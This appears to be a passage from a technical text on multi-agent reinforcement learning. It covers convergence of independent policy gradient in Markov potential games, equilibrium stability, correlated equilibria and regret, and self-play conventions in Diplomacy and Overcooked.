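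$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

for every player i, every starting state and all policies. V_i is player i's expected total reward and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. As *Reinforcement Learning* notes, any set of policies that maximizes Φ is a Nash equilibrium, and a finite game of this kind always has an equilibrium in deterministic policies.

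Games in which all players receive the same reward qualify as Markov potential games. So do games that are potential games in every state, provided that the players' actions don't affect which state comes next. Without that condition, a game can be a potential game in every state and still be competitive overall. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states in which player A always earns 2 in the first state and player B always earns 2 in the second, whatever they do. Their actions affect only the next state. They stay in the current state if they choose the same action and switch if they choose different ones. In the first state A wants to match and B wants to differ, so they are playing matching pennies over the next state, and the game has no deterministic equilibrium.

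Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a zero-sum state, for example when each player later receives the reward the other earned in that state.

### Why independent learners converge in these games

In a Markov potential game, each player's value is a shared potential function Φ plus a term that her own policy doesn't affect, so her value and Φ have the same gradient with respect to her policy. If all players take gradient steps at the same time, each using only her own rewards, their combined move is exactly one gradient step up Φ. The players therefore have a common objective that improves at every step, which gradient learners in most games lack.

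As in the minimization of a single function, the players must therefore find a nearly stationary point in a limited number of steps. At such a point every tabular player is nearly best-responding to the others, as long as the starting states cover the whole game, so the policies are close to a Nash equilibrium. With exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues prove that players reach a point where nobody can gain more than ε within

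$$T=\frac{16\,n\,\gamma\,D^2 S A\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}$$

steps. Here n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any player has, γ the discount factor and Φ_max a bound on the potential. D measures how much more often some policies visit a state than the game starts there.

The theorem guarantees that at least one set of policies reached during training is close to an equilibrium, but it doesn't identify which one or guarantee that the last set is close. The equilibrium also may not be the best one. When players estimate their gradients from sampled games, the bound on the number of steps is of order 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the bound by a million.

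Leonardos and colleagues tested the method on a game in which eight agents choose among four locations. An agent's reward is the number of agents at its location, multiplied by a weight that is highest at location D and second highest at C. If more than four agents gather in one place, the game moves to a bad state in which everyone earns much less. It returns to the good state only when no location has more than two agents. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between C and D in the good state and to put two agents at each location in the bad one.

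Training worked under much looser conditions than the theorem requires. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's formula gives about 10¹³ steps for ε = 1, even if D and Φ_max are both 1. It also gives a learning rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, while the researchers used 10⁻⁴, which is about 6,000 times larger. At 10⁻³, the agents no longer converged consistently.

The same game also shows the second kind of failure. There are 70 ways to choose which four agents go to C. If an agent that learned to go to D in one run replaces an agent that went to C in another, five agents go to D. The game then drops into the bad state, even though both groups had converged to equilibrium.

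More recent theorems strengthen the guarantee for tabular players. *Natural policy gradient* is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, not by how much its parameters do. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) reports proofs that its last iterate converges in Markov potential games with constant learning rates. The paper also lists convergence results for players who maximize their average reward per step, and for players whose policies must satisfy constraints. Outside potential games, it reports that natural policy gradient converges globally in general-sum linear-quadratic games that last a fixed number of steps, whereas ordinary policy gradient can cycle in the infinite-horizon version.

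### A case where networks helped

Researchers have also seen a neural policy converge faster than a tabular one in potential games. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, used a coordination game with two, three or five agents. Each agent is in position 0 or 1 and chooses which to aim for next, reaching it 90% of the time. All agents share one reward. With two agents, the reward is 3 if both are in position 0, 2 if both are in position 1, and 0 if they differ.

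The tabular agents used a *softmax*, the many-action version of the sigmoid, with a separate parameter for each state and action. With five agents there are 32 states and two actions, so each agent had 64 parameters. The neural agents used a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which has more than 2,000 parameters, to produce the same 64 probabilities. Under ordinary policy gradient, the neural agents converged faster than the tabular ones and reached a higher total reward. Early in training they were also ahead of tabular agents that used natural policy gradient, but the natural-gradient agents finished with the highest reward.

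The comparison shows that networks don't always slow convergence, but it doesn't show that they bring agents closer to equilibrium in general. Every gradient was exact, and the networks were large enough to behave much like tables. All the methods used a learning rate of 0.1. A network's Jacobian rescales each step, so the same learning rate can move a neural policy faster than a tabular one, and a higher rate might have helped the tabular agents too. Tabular softmax is also a slow baseline, because its gradients fade as probabilities approach 0 or 1. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023), however, softmax agents converged faster than agents that adjusted their probabilities directly in a version of the eight-agent game, and softmax agents using natural policy gradient were the fastest. Chen and colleagues' theorems cover only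 tabular policies.

They also measured the *price of anarchy*, the players' total reward as a fraction of the highest total that any policies could achieve. In the two-agent game, two agents that always aim for position 0 earn an average of 0.81 × 3 + 0.01 × 2 = 2.45 per round. If both always aim for position 1, they earn 0.81 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.65, and an agent that deviates alone earns 0.45. Both conventions are equilibria, so each has a Nash gap of zero, but agents that settle on the second lose about a third of the available reward.

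Theorems have begun to cover function approximation as well. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, replace the table with a linear function of known features. They assume that, for every set of policies, this function can exactly represent each player's action values, averaged over the other players' actions. Players then reach an error of ε after on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of states and grows only polynomially with the number of players.

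Errors in the value estimates still matter a great deal. In the bound, they contribute to the Nash gap in proportion to the cube root of ε/(1 − γ)⁵, where ε is the mean squared error. For γ = 0.99, keeping this contribution below 1 requires an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰, even if all the other factors are 1. Ding and colleagues expect their analysis can be extended to some overparameterized networks, but leave this to future work.

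An agent may not know whether it is in a cooperative or a competitive game, and a learning rule that works in one can fail in the other. Ding and colleagues note that their main method can diverge in zero-sum matrix games. They prove that a form of optimistic gradient learning, combined with a slowly changing value estimate, converges in both two-player zero-sum games and two-player games with a shared reward, even if the players don't know which kind they are playing. The proof is for tabular policies, and its error bound shrinks only as T^(−1/6) over T steps.

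### Convergence near an equilibrium

General stochastic games have no potential function, but learners that start close to certain equilibria still converge to them. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, prove this for tabular policy gradient with noisy gradients and any number of players. Write v(π) for the list of all players' gradients at the policies π. An equilibrium π\* is *stable* if

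$$v(\pi)\cdot(\pi-\pi^*)<0$$

for all nearby policies π, which means that the players' combined gradient always points partly back towards π\*. If the players start near such an equilibrium and take small enough steps, they converge to it with probability as close to one as desired. The result concerns the policies that the players actually use, not an average or the best one along the way.

When an equilibrium pulls players back strongly enough, those who estimate gradients from their own rewards approach it at a rate of n^(−1/4) after n episodes. If the equilibrium is deterministic, they can reach it exactly in a finite number of episodes. In the driving game, when both drivers mostly keep left, keeping left is strictly better for each of them, so the gradient pushes them into a corner of the strategy space. An unlucky gradient estimate could still knock them out of it. Giannou and colleagues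 prevent this by adding up all the gradient steps before projecting the sum onto the permitted policies, so the accumulated push eventually outweighs any later error.

These theorems don't help with games like matching pennies, where v(π)·(π − π\*) is zero everywhere and the equilibrium therefore isn't stable in this sense. Giannou and colleagues also say it is hard to construct a non-deterministic equilibrium that meets their middle condition, so the results may be of little use in games like poker, where players need to randomize.

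The theorems also cannot be extended to every starting point without assuming more about the game. If there are several equilibria, the starting point and the noise decide which one the players reach, and some games also have cycles that attract learners. The result does not imply that randomly initialized agents start close enough to any equilibrium to converge to it. Giannou and colleagues leave deep reinforcement learning policies to future work.

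### What low regret delivers

Since no uncoupled learning rule of the usual kind can guarantee a Nash equilibrium in every game, many theorems guarantee a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium instead. In the driving game, for example, a mediator could toss a coin and tell both drivers to keep left or both to keep right, and neither would gain by disobeying. The coarse version is weaker because a player has to choose between following the mediator and playing one fixed action before she hears the recommendation.

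Vanishing regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues describe V-learning, an algorithm by Jin and colleagues whose record of play approaches such an equilibrium in general stochastic games. The error in this approximation shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can include actions that always score less than another available action. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0.5 for each player. A fourth action, "bad rock", works like rock but always scores 0.1 less. If both players cycle in step through bad rock, paper and scissors, they tie every round and average about 0.47. No fixed action would have averaged more than 0.17 against the opponent's record, so neither player has any regret. But each would have done better to replace every bad rock with an ordinary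 one. A correlated equilibrium rules this out because it requires that no player can gain by switching from a recommended action, and a player told to play bad rock would gain by playing rock.

Both kinds of equilibrium also describe the group's joint behaviour, not a strategy that one player can take elsewhere. The players can reproduce the record of past play only if they all draw the same past round, which requires a shared source of randomness. If the two drivers who kept left half the time and right half the time each tossed their own coin instead, they would choose the same side only half the time. An agent that joins a group of strangers doesn't share a source of randomness with them.

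### People who don't follow the learning rule

The convergence theorems for potential games assume every player updates her policy by the prescribed rule. People don't, so the equilibrium agents reach in training may be unrelated to how people play.

One guarantee that survives is that a learner in a repeated one-shot game can keep its regret low however the others behave. If people keep right for 1,000 rounds and the learner's regret is at most √T over T rounds, it scores at least about 968 out of 1,000, even if it starts on the left. But it has to keep learning after training ends, and some of that learning comes from collisions. The guarantee also doesn't extend to all games with many states.

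Low regret can be a poor goal with people who reciprocate. Suppose a learner plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. A learner that always defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. It has no regret, because no fixed action would have earned more against the same sequence of moves. Always cooperating would have earned it 3 per round, but regret doesn't count this loss because it is calculated as if the other player's moves would have stayed the same.

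The best-known evidence that self-play can settle on the wrong conventions comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and attacks often succeed only with another player's support. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced an agent that learned without any human data and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, the same approach produced a strategy incompatible with the play of agents trained on human games, which the researchers saw as evidence of multiple equilibria.

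The theory predicts this contrast between the two versions, since only the two-player one is zero-sum between two sides. However, nobody can compute the Nash gap in a game as large as seven-player Diplomacy, so the agent may have been in a different equilibrium from the human-like players, or may not have reached one at all.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) addresses the problem by penalizing the agent for straying from a policy that imitates human players. The same kind of penalty stops learners from circling, but because the reference policy here imitates people, it also keeps the agent close to the conventions they use. In a tournament with human players, two agents trained this way had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

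The driving game shows how strong the pull has to be. Let p be the probability that an agent keeps right, q the probability that its training partner does, and ρ the probability in the human data. With a penalty of weight α, the agent's best policy satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}+\frac{2q-1}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose people keep right 99% of the time, so the first term on the right-hand side is about 4.6. If α = 0.2 and the partner always keeps left, the sum is −0.4 and the agent keeps right 40% of the time. As the two agents adjust to each other, they move to the human convention. If α = 0.1, the sum is −5.4, and two agents that start on the left will stay there more than 99% of the time. Agents that start from the human policy end up on the right in both cases, so the starting policy can matter as much as the penalty. A very strong penalty also makes the agent copy people's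 mistakes along with their conventions.

The problem also arises when all the players share a goal. In 2019, Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver dishes together in a shared kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with such a model. Experiments with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with a human model seemed to do better because they adapted to what their partner was doing, whereas self-play agents had only needed to coordinate with themselves.
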